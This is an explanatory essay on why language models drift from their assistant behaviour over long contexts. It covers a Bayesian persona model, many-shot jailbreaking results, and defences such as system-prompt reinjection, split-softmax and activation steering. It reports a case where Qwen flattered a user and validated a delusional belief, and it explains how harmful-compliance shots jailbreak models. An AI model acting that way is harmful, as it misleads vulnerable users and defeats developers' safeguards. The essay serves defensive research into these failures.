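# Countermeasures against behaviour shift accumulated over long contexts

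## How accumulated context changes behaviour, and what a defence can change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models run chat assistants and software agents that work on a task for hours, and they can behave differently late in a long conversation or task than at its start. They may copy bad examples from the earlier text, stop following their instructions, or stop behaving like the assistant their developers trained. Drift is any such change caused by the text so far. Developers try to reduce it by repeating the instructions, cutting or summarising old text, screening inputs, training the model further, and intervening in its internal computations. How well these methods can work depends on why drift happens.

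*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a stand-in for a real user asks Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether AI systems are conscious. At first Qwen hedges and tells the user that it is not aware in the way they are, but the user keeps insisting that something more is going on. Some turns later, the user mentions that their family is worried about them, and Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." Later it calls the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. A single staged conversation shows only that such a shift can happen, but this one happened without any retraining, as the text in Qwen's context grew.

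Drift depends on the content of the added text, not just its length. Lu and colleagues also tested Qwen and two other open models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. By a measure of internal activity, the models stayed close to their usual manner in coding and writing help, but ended up far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. An explanation of drift therefore has to account for the effect of content.

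### Continuing a character

A model's context is all the text before its next output: the system prompt (the developer's initial instructions), the conversation, any tool results, and the model's own earlier replies. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, so any difference between the first reply and the fortieth comes from the context or from randomness in picking tokens.

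Examples are an especially effective kind of context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to match names with nationalities. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the context change what the model does but not its weights. A shot is one example of a request with its response, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens or hundreds of them. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with shots that show an assistant misbehaving and puts their actual request at the end.

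The context also determines which character is speaking. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. To predict the dialogue in a novel well, it has to keep track of what each character wants and how each one talks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call such a character a persona and claim that chat models still work this way. Later, in post-training, developers reinforce helpful and harmless replies, which refines one persona, the Assistant. Users of a chat model mostly talk with that character. The model is then something like an author writing the Assistant as a character in a story.

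Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated this simulator view. They credit, among others, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022), Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023), and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025). Nostalgebraist's argument bears directly on drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises it as follows: post-training never defines the Assistant coherently, so the model fills in the underspecified character with patterns from pretraining and from post-training data that describe assistants of quite different kinds. If that is right, a good deal of the character could depend on the context.

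Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 researchers made a rudimentary assistant from a plain text predictor by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The samples showed an assistant behaving helpfully, and the model continued the pattern. A many-shot jailbreak works the same way, but its samples show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

Some of the newest support for the view comes from training rather than from contexts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models were trained further on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories gave no direct information about it. For example, if helpful, friendly characters in the stories talk about crows on a certain cue, the Assistant may pick up the habit. We would expect this if the model treats the Assistant as one character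 among many. The result does not show that a long conversation can replace the Assistant with another character.

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete the view is. Automated search can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see how gibberish could be evidence about the Assistant's character. They suggest that such strings exploit bugs in the model, which then portrays the character badly. That may well be right, but it would still mean that some text changes behaviour without being evidence about anyone's character.

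### The odds on an unwanted persona

If a model continues a character, it needs a way to get from the text to the character. Xie and colleagues worked out how this could go, though for tasks and not for personas. They begin from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. They call the hidden theme behind such regularities a concept, and a model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the opening sentences. A bare list of names and nationalities is a strange document, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the same inference can still find the concept that the lines share. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, with each concept weighted by its probability given the prompt:

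P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

After n examples, a rival concept's weight relative to the right one includes a factor exp(n × r). Here r is the average over the examples of log(p_rival / p_right), where p_rival and p_right are an example's probabilities under the rival and the right concept. If the examples are less probable under the rival, r is negative and the factor shrinks exponentially as n grows. If this holds for every rival, the right concept has nearly all the weight after enough examples.

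Xie and colleagues prove this under strong assumptions. They assume that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical processes that step between hidden states and emit a token at each step, and that the language model fits this mixture exactly. They also assume that training covered the concept behind the prompt, and that each example does more to distinguish that concept from every alternative than the prompt's unusual format does to obscure it. Real training text is not such a mixture and no real model fits its data exactly, so the theorem does not directly apply to chat models. On a small artificial dataset drawn from such a mixture, both transformers (the usual architecture for today's language models) and an older kind of network did learn in context, and the concept structure in the data was crucial. The experiments also showed two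 effects beyond the theory. Larger models learned better in context even when they predicted the training data no better, and the order of the examples affected the results.

To get from tasks to drift, put personas in the place of concepts. Let U be an unwanted persona, A the Assistant and x the context. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each persona after the model has read x:

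P(U | x) = P(x | U) × P(U) / P(x)

P(A | x) = P(x | A) × P(A) / P(x)

Divide the line for U by the line for A, and P(x) cancels:

P(U | x) / P(A | x) = [P(U) / P(A)] × [P(x | U) / P(x | A)]

On the left are the posterior odds, the odds of the unwanted persona once the model has read the context. On the right are the prior odds, which hold before it has read anything, and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under U than under A. Suppose that the context consists of n examples, and that they are independent of one another once the persona is fixed. Then the likelihood ratio is a product of n smaller ratios, one for each example. Logarithms turn products into sums:

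log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [P(x₁ | U) / P(x₁ | A)] + … + log [P(xₙ | U) / P(xₙ | A)]

Each term after the prior is the evidence from one example. Messages in a real conversation depend on one another, but the equation still holds if each ratio uses the probabilities of a message given everything that came before it.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to compare one target persona with everything else. The odds determine behaviour because the model's next words are again an average, now over personas. While the odds strongly favour the Assistant, the average is nearly identical to the Assistant's own reply. The derivation is only algebra, so it doesn't show that real models behave as though they kept such odds, but Bigelow and colleagues report that the equation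 closely fits the averaged answers of some small models.

Training sets the prior odds. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, and post-training makes the Assistant far more probable than the others. Post-training may do little else. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that it lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour but leaves the model as able as before to learn that behaviour from examples. The system prompt is part of the context, not the prior. It usually comes first and counts as evidence for the Assistant.

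How much evidence an example gives about a persona depends on how much the example's probability differs between personas. A polite greeting is about as probable from one persona as from another, so it contributes almost nothing, however often it recurs. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) measured this difference in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, and G. compared how probable each summary was under the role that produced it and under the plain Assistant. The gap was large for a dragon or a pirate and close to zero for a librarian or a professor.

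G. also observed what looks like the updating itself. The model answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to it with the instruction to be a helpful assistant, and measured its surprise, meaning how improbable it found each token. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times what it was under the matching role, but by token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. Bayesian updating should produce this narrowing, as each word in character raises the odds of that role. But surprise would also fall in a program that merely picked up the vocabulary and rhythm of the last few lines, and G. calls the Bayesian reading speculative.

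Evidence can also favour the Assistant. In another conversation staged by Lu and colleagues, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, of the kind an assistant usually gets. After enough of them, Qwen refused the next harmful request, which was for a fake passport, in half of the runs. In the equation, the how-to exchanges were negative terms in the sum.

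The model's own replies also affect the probability of each persona, since they go back into the context. Within a single conversation, they help settle which persona the model takes on, and a reply in the unwanted persona's voice raises the odds of more like it. But if a model followed the equation exactly, the words it drew from its own predictions would leave the expected probability of each persona unchanged. A shift away from the Assistant that shows up across many conversations needs another source, such as the user, an attacker's shots or the results of a tool.

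Some invented numbers illustrate the equation. Suppose the prior odds of the unwanted persona are 1 to 10,000, and each shot is 1.5 times as probable under that persona as under the Assistant. The natural log of the prior odds is then −9.21, and each shot adds 0.405. Since 9.21 / 0.405 is about 22.7, the odds pass even at the 23rd shot. The probability of the unwanted persona rises sharply around that point, from about 0.6% after 10 shots to 25% after 20 and 95% after 30. Someone who tested this hypothetical model with 10 shots would probably conclude that it was safe.

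A defender could make the prior odds 100 times smaller, which moves the crossing to 35 shots, or halve the evidence per shot by lowering the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.22, which moves it to 46. With these ratios, the smaller prior adds about 11 shots to what an attacker needs, whatever the prior was to begin with, while halving the evidence doubles the number needed. If the evidence per shot were zero, no number of shots would reach the crossing.

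Real models seem to need more shots than a plain sum implies. Bigelow and colleagues let the total evidence grow in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of shots and α sets how quickly extra shots lose their force. They include this discount because earlier measurements called for it. The derivation above does not supply it. The same invented figures show how much can depend on α:

| Defence | Shots to even odds, plain sum (α = 0) | Shots to even odds, strong discount (α = 0.5) |
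|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 516 |
| Prior odds 100 times smaller | 35 | 1,161 |
| Evidence per shot halved | 46 | 2,064 |

With the discount, a smaller prior buys far more than 11 shots. It still only postpones the crossing.

### Where a defence can act

The equation, together with the machinery that turns odds into words, leaves five places for a defence to work on:

- The prior odds. Training can make the unwanted persona less probable before the model has read anything.
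- The evidence per example. Training, or a different framing of the same text, can make an example count for less.
- The evidence left in the context. A fresh start, a trim or a summary takes examples away, and a filter can remove them before the model reads them. A reminder of the instructions leaves them in and adds a term on the Assistant's side.
- The internal state that carries the odds. An engineer can alter the activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its next word.
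- The output. A checker can block a bad reply after the model has written it.

Framing can change what an example is evidence of, and Marks and colleagues describe a parallel from training. A model trained to slip insecure code into ordinary programming tasks can become malicious in areas unrelated to code. This does not happen if the training requests openly ask for insecure code. The code is the same, but writing it on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice.

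A defence acts on the mechanism if it changes the prior odds, the evidence per example or the evidence left in the context. Blocking a reply changes none of these unless the software also deletes the reply from the conversation, which removes that one piece of evidence. Otherwise, the next reply starts from the odds that the context had already produced.

Altering the internal state is a borderline case. The standard method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations. Bigelow and colleagues argue that this adds a constant to the log posterior odds, whatever the context contains. Mathematically, this is the same as changing the prior odds, which is how they interpret steering. If they are right, steering acts on the mechanism, but it leaves every example in the context and doesn't change the weights. When the steering stops, the old odds return, except for any shift caused by the better-behaved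 replies added in the meantime.

Activation capping is harder to interpret as a change of prior. It alters the activations only when they pass a set limit along some direction, so it does nothing while the model is behaving normally, then keeps them at that limit however much evidence arrives. No fixed shift in the prior odds would do this, so capping is closer to overriding the combined effect of prior and evidence.

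### Other proposed causes of drift

This account assumes that the model's behaviour shifts because evidence adds up over the context, but there are other possible explanations. One is weakening attention to the system prompt. Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that a persona set in the system prompt faded within a few turns, and they attributed this to the model attending to that prompt less and less. Another is loss of text. A context has a maximum length, and if the software discards the oldest part to make room, any instructions in that part no longer reach the model.

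The remaining candidate is the influence of the latest message. From the content of a user's message, Lu and colleagues could predict fairly well how Assistant-like the next reply would be inside the model (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect). They could hardly predict how much this internal measure would change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They point out that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far, so accumulated context may still have an effect through it. But if each message simply added its evidence to a running total, and the internal measure tracked that total, the message should predict the change in the measure better than its level, which is the opposite of what they found.

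## How well the Bayesian account fits real models

If a model adds up evidence about its persona, its behaviour should change with the number of shots in a regular way. Anil, Durmus and colleagues made the first large measurement of this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Their longest prompts held hundreds of shots. In some prompts, the assistant helps with harmful requests. In others, it answers yes-or-no personality questions as a psychopath might, or insults a user who has asked something innocent.

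On Claude 2.0, 5 shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful replies to harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to change all five models' answers.

To see changes while harmful replies are still very rare, Anil and colleagues mostly tracked the negative logarithm of the harmful reply's probability, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. It followed a power law:

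average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−s) + F

Here n is the number of shots, and F is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's intercept and s sets its slope, and each doubling of the shots divides the quantity by the same factor. When Anil and colleagues changed the format of the shots, for example by swapping the user and assistant labels, the intercept moved but the slope barely changed. Ordinary safety training also moved mainly the intercept. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes.

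Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law for harmless examples, with right answers becoming more probable as models saw more shots from six sets of questions on trivia, logic and common sense. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with bad examples. If so, a defence that stops a model learning from bad examples may also stop it learning from good ones.

Simply summing the evidence doesn't predict a power law, though. In the earlier invented example, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a ratio of 1.5 per shot, the negative log of the unwanted persona's probability is 5.2 after 10 shots, 1.4 after 20 and 0.0009 after 40. The doubling from 10 to 20 divides it by almost 4, and the doubling from 20 to 40 by about 1,500, whereas a power law would divide it by the same factor each time. An average over many requests, each with its own crossing point, would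 fall more smoothly than any single curve, so the measurements could still fit the Bayesian account. They don't show that it is correct, because Anil and colleagues derived power laws without assuming a persona. They used two simplified models of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next.

The effect of the shots' topics is better evidence that models infer a character. Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception after shots on other subjects. Shots that all concerned discrimination failed, but shots drawn from every harmful category except deception worked as well as shots about deception itself. On the Bayesian reading, the narrow set suggests a prejudiced character, while the varied set suggests one who will help with anything. A mechanism that only copied the nearest matching example would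 be unlikely to produce such different results from the two sets.

### A Bayesian law for the same curves

Arora and colleagues derived a curve from Bayes' theorem and compared it with the power law. They assume that all the examples are equally informative and, in the practical version, that the model weighs the task behind the examples against everything else:

P(next example | n examples) = [P₊^(Kn+1) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) × ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) × ρ₋]

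ρ₊ is the prior for the task that produced the examples, and ρ₋ is the prior for the alternatives. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a single example under that task and under the alternatives. K is the learning efficiency, the share of a full Bayesian update that one example produces. Arora and colleagues added it because an example can be many tokens long and some examples are more informative than others.

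The formula is again a weighted average. The prediction mixes P₊ and P₋, and the logarithm of the odds between the two tasks is

log(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + K × n × log(P₊ / P₋)

This is the persona equation with every shot adding the same evidence, K × log(P₊ / P₋). The prediction depends on the priors when there are no shots and levels off at P₊ when there are very many.

The first tests used small transformers trained on artificial data of the kind Xie and colleagues introduced, drawn in equal shares from five hidden Markov models. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with the power law, a variant of it that levels off at both ends, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. They scored each curve by its typical error divided by the average value it had to predict. When fitted to all the data, the four curves scored between 0.0268 and 0.0279, and the Bayesian curve was marginally the worst.

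Its advantage appeared when they fitted the curves to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve's error was then 0.0493, against 0.0621 for the power law, 0.0814 for the logistic curve and 0.1138 for the bounded power law. With more data to fit, the lead over the power law vanished, as these averages over five model depths show:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Error of the Bayesian law | Error of the power law |
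|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 |
| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 |

The derivation helps when data are scarce, such as when a developer wants to forecast a many-shot failure from a few shots. The fitted values are more persuasive as evidence for Bayesian updating, because they can be checked against known features of the data, while a power law has no terms that allow this. The priors came out roughly equal, as they should for data drawn equally from five sources, and K rose when the examples were longer and so carried more information.

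The Bayesian curve and three alternatives fit real models almost equally well. Arora and colleagues took seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and filled their contexts with shots from six datasets. Two datasets tested reasoning or common knowledge, three tested malign personality traits, and one contained harmful requests. The average errors were 0.1599 for the logistic curve, 0.1628 for the Bayesian, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1675 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian curve's.

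On harmful requests, which matter most for drift, the Bayesian curve fits less well than these averages suggest. With Llama 3.1 405B, its error was at most about 0.015 on the personality tests but 0.35 on harmful requests. With Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was 1.21, so the curve typically missed by more than the average value it was predicting. The other three curves did about as badly. This may be partly because some models rarely comply, which makes small misses large relative to a tiny average. Even so, the fits are too poor to treat as a precise law of jailbreaking.

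### Whether training changes only the prior

To see what safety training changes, Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had only pretraining, and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta post-trained. Instruct had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, both on harmful requests and on all three personality tests, but the posterior probability of that behaviour still saturated with enough shots. This is their main evidence from real models that post-training changes only the prior.

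The fitted learning efficiencies don't support quite so clean a conclusion:

| Test | K in Base | K in Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

K is less than half as large in Instruct as in Base on the personality tests, but more than twice as large on harmful requests. The per-example probabilities also changed. For harmful requests, P₊ is about 0.85 in Base and 0.39 in Instruct, so by this fit Instruct is less likely to begin the harmful reply even when the posterior is saturated. The test measured only the probability of the reply's opening words. Since the evidence per shot depends on K, P₊ and P₋ together, we can't tell from K alone whether that evidence rose or fell. The comparison does show that the tuned model can still learn unsafe behaviour from examples. The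 stronger claim that tuning changed only the prior rests on one pair of models.

Arora and colleagues controlled the training of the toy models, and the result depended on its amount and kind. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on samples of the wanted behaviour, in this case text from one of the five hidden Markov models. As the amount of fine-tuning increased, the fitted prior jumped abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more training before the jump. Small amounts strongly changed the prior but left the per-example probabilities mostly unchanged. Larger amounts also lowered those probabilities for the other four sources.

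Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. It changed the per-example probabilities for every source and lowered them for the favoured one. Arora and colleagues describe this drop as a known failure of the method, since a model can widen the gap between two texts while both become less probable. With enough DPO, all four curves fitted worse. Training can evidently change more than the prior, at least in a small model, though some of the change may be damage to the model.

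Arora and colleagues say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners, because other curves fit equally well. They call the Bayesian interpretation compatible with the behaviour of real models, which seems right to me only in a weak sense, since many mechanisms could produce a smooth, saturating curve.

### Tests with a known right answer

Coin flips allow a stricter test because the exact Bayesian answer is known. If a reasoner starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees h heads in n flips, it should put the chance of heads on the next flip at (1 + h) / (2 + n). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared several small open models with this kind of Bayesian ideal. All of them initially expected heads too often. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model was instruction-tuned, and even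 then it still leaned towards heads. Showing a model a list of flips changed its predictions much more.

When shown coin flips, the models broadly followed Bayesian updating but gave older flips less weight. Gupta and colleagues modelled this with a discount factor γ. After each flip, their rule multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by γ, then adds one to the count for the new flip. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 to 0.91 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Under this rule, all past flips together can never weigh more than 1 / (1 − γ) new ones, which is about 11 for Mistral 7B Instruct and fewer than 2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (γ = 0.47).

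If a chat model discounted shots in the same way while its trained prior, which is in the weights, did not fade, the behaviour would plateau. In the invented example, even at γ = 0.91 the evidence would level off at about 4.5, less than half of the 9.21 needed, so no number of shots would make the unwanted persona as likely as the Assistant. The harmful-response rates that Anil and colleagues measured were still climbing at prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, so forgetting this strong can hardly be general. The coin test also favoured forgetting, because the flips switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would discount old flips too.

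Gupta and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much attention a model gave to a stretch of flips and how close its estimate came to the Bayesian answer (R of 0.02 and −0.03 for the two kinds of stretch). This is a mild reason to doubt that weakening attention to the system prompt alone explains drift, although a list of coin flips is very different from a system prompt.

Newer tests found that models can update too little or too much. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave 100 coin flips to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion weights. The smaller models often stayed too close to even odds. The larger ones told the coins apart better but often moved towards certainty when the flips justified only a moderate estimate. The models' estimates also depended on whether the flips arrived one per turn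 or all in a single prompt, especially for the smaller models. An exact Bayesian would give the same answer either way, because the evidence is the same.

Another test by Samanta and colleagues may be more important for drift. It used film ratings from a viewer of unknown type to examine both steps of the Bayesian account, in which a model infers a persona and then bases its reply on that inference. Larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the viewer's next rating any better. If the same gap exists for personas, a model could register strong evidence for an unwanted character and still behave much like the Assistant, or register little evidence and behave like that character anyway. In a further test, models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. They favoured the person telling the story more when they talked with that person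 than when they read the same account.

Exact Bayesian prediction also requires that adding imaginary data drawn from the reasoner's own predictions leave its estimate unchanged on average. This condition is separate from how well any curve fits. Suppose that 30 of 50 coin flips were heads, so the estimated probability of heads on the next flip is 31/52. If the reasoner draws an imaginary flip from that prediction and adds it to the record, heads would raise the estimate to 32/53 and tails would lower it to 31/53. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average exactly 31/52.

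This is the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state it for data whose order carries no information:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Under the Bayesian account, a model given the first n observations must make the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one, when the model itself generates the observations in between. Falck and colleagues illustrate this with a drug trial that has results from 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a model to invent the other 50 results, the average prediction should not change. If it does, the model has created knowledge out of nothing, which they call an introspective hallucination.

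Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. When the models extended a record of 50 coin flips by another 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the models extended the same record by 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an invented medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

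The conclusion stands for exact Bayesian updating, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that models behave roughly as if they kept odds on personas. Falck and colleagues used small synthetic datasets, whereas the order of messages in a conversation carries information, so the property need not hold in this form for conversations. They also point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run of generated text. But an agent that works for hours produces such a run. If its predictions shift, on average, merely because it reads its own output, it can drift without an attacker or a misleading user.

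### What other explanations predict

Competing explanations of drift disagree about the shape of the change and about what brings it on:

| Explanation | Shape of the change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence adds up in full | Little change, then a steep rise, then saturation | The content of the whole context |
| Old evidence fades | A rise to a partial level, then a plateau | The content of recent text |
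| Attention to the system prompt weakens | Gradual from the start | Length, whatever the content |
| The software cuts off old instructions | Sudden | Length relative to the limit |

Length alone explains the shift poorly, since Lu and colleagues found a contrast between coding and therapy-like conversations. Success in the jailbreaking tests also depended on how varied the shots were. Weakening attention to instructions could still contribute, since it may make a model easier for the rest of the context to influence.

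The shape of the change is less decisive. *Drift No More?* reports drift that levels off, and ContextEcho reports drift that sets in early, neither of which looks like a slow build-up followed by a sudden crossing. The Bayesian account can explain both, since behaviour would level off once the posterior saturates or new messages stop favouring either persona, and would change early if the opening messages carried strong evidence. The strong influence of the latest message in Lu and colleagues' data is harder to explain, and fits better with the evidence from older messages fading. The account risks fitting any result if the strength of the evidence is chosen after the fact. A fairer test would measure the evidence in each message beforehand, as G. did for summaries written in different roles, and then use it to predict the whole curve.

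### Conversations between two models

When two copies of one model talk to each other, no human steers the conversation, so the model's own tendencies can show. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations started in a shared region, but each model's final replies gathered in a separate one. For each of the eight models compared, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the model's own endpoints. The separation persisted when the researchers replaced the supporter and opposer roles with a neutral one, and selected models returned to similar regions in repeated runs.

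The best-known case is Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Anthropic reported that more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies, so a small bias compounds. In the debates, models without assigned sides settled at their own characteristic levels of support for the topic, and their opinions did not keep hardening.

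The models differed in how much they influenced each other. When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints the same models reached when each talked to itself. This distance shrank by 68% when GPT-4o mini was paired with GPT-4.1 nano, but grew slightly when Grok 4.1 was paired with Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way along the line to its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

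We would expect a stable endpoint if a persona's posterior had saturated, and a model that barely moves could have a strong prior. But the vectors describe finished text rather than the model's odds on each persona, and the last turn of any debate differs from its opening. The debates also don't test the martingale property, even though the models wrote nearly all the text, because each copy reads its partner's replies as someone else's words. Those words may differ from what it would have predicted from that speaker, so they can count as new evidence, and a partner that talks like an assistant is unusual evidence. A model that merely imitated its partner's tone would drift in much the same way.

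## Repeating the system prompt and other reminders

The simplest defence against drift is reinjection, which means repeating the system prompt, or a shorter reminder of it, later in the context. It needs no retraining or access to the weights, so anyone who builds software around a model can use it. On the Bayesian account, reinjection leaves the unwanted evidence in place and adds evidence intended to outweigh it.

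Chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation as a list of messages each time it needs a reply. To remind the model, the software adds a message, hidden from the user, near the end of the list. The message may contain the full system prompt, a sentence or two pointing back to it, or a correction written for the occasion. The software may add it before every reply, at fixed intervals, at random, or only when a monitor detects drift. Some systems use only one reminder, such as ContextEcho's inserted anchor. Others add reminders only at particular moments, restating constraints after a summary or wrapping a warning around a suspicious prompt.

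The number of tokens that reminders add varies widely with their length and frequency. If the system prompt is 1,000 tokens long and the conversation lasts 100 turns, repeating the prompt on every turn adds 100,000 tokens by the end, and repeating it every tenth turn adds 10,000. A 50-token reminder every tenth turn adds only 500. These tokens take up room in the context and make every later reply more expensive. The software can delete each reminder once the model has replied, so that the context never holds more than one extra copy, but this also removes the evidence that the reminder provided.

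### Whether attention to the instructions fades

The usual argument for repeating the system prompt is that the original loses influence as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a mechanism for this that they call attention decay.

The researchers first measured the drift. They had two copies of a chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt and one playing the user. They then returned to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and had the other copy answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For example, if the system prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe question was what a tourist does in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts,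 covering areas such as answer formats, characters, languages and facts to remember.

Over 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat drifted significantly from its system prompt within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost about 10%. The copy under test also began to follow its partner's system prompt, though it had seen only messages written under that prompt. Fading instructions alone wouldn't explain this, but accumulating evidence or plain imitation would.

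To look for a cause, Li and colleagues turned to attention. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far and draws more information from the tokens with more weight. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens when the model computes token t

Li and colleagues tracked this share of attention over 12 conversations in Llama 2 7B, a smaller model than the one in the drift test. In the head they plotted, it stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk with every added token, whoever wrote it. They also prove, for a simplified transformer, that the vectors for the model's own tokens stay within a narrow region determined by the prompt, and argue that text the model didn't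 write widens that region. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which a model's own words leave the odds unchanged on average while someone else's words can shift them, although the share of attention doesn't measure those odds.

If the model pays too little attention to the system prompt, an engineer with access to its internals can make it pay more. Li and colleagues call their method split-softmax. It rescales the weights in every head:

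new weight of a system-prompt token = old weight × π^k / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The new weights still sum to 1, and the system prompt's share of attention rises from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. Smaller values of k make the effect stronger. If the system prompt has 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20%. Each token in the prompt gets five times its old weight, and every other token loses about a sixth of its weight.

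Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on Llama 2 70B Chat, in 16-turn conversations with five system prompts. Reinjection inserted the system prompt before each user message with a set probability. Classifier-free guidance ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. To check whether the methods made the model worse at other things, the researchers also measured its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All three methods reduced accuracy as they increased stability. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax was at least as stable as the others. Its advantage came early in the conversation, while reinjection did better in the later turns. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly after that.

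This evidence does not establish that fading attention causes drift. Li and colleagues say their measurements show only that the two occur together. The improvement from split-softmax is somewhat better evidence, because the method changes attention directly. However, increasing the weight on an instruction would probably make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift.

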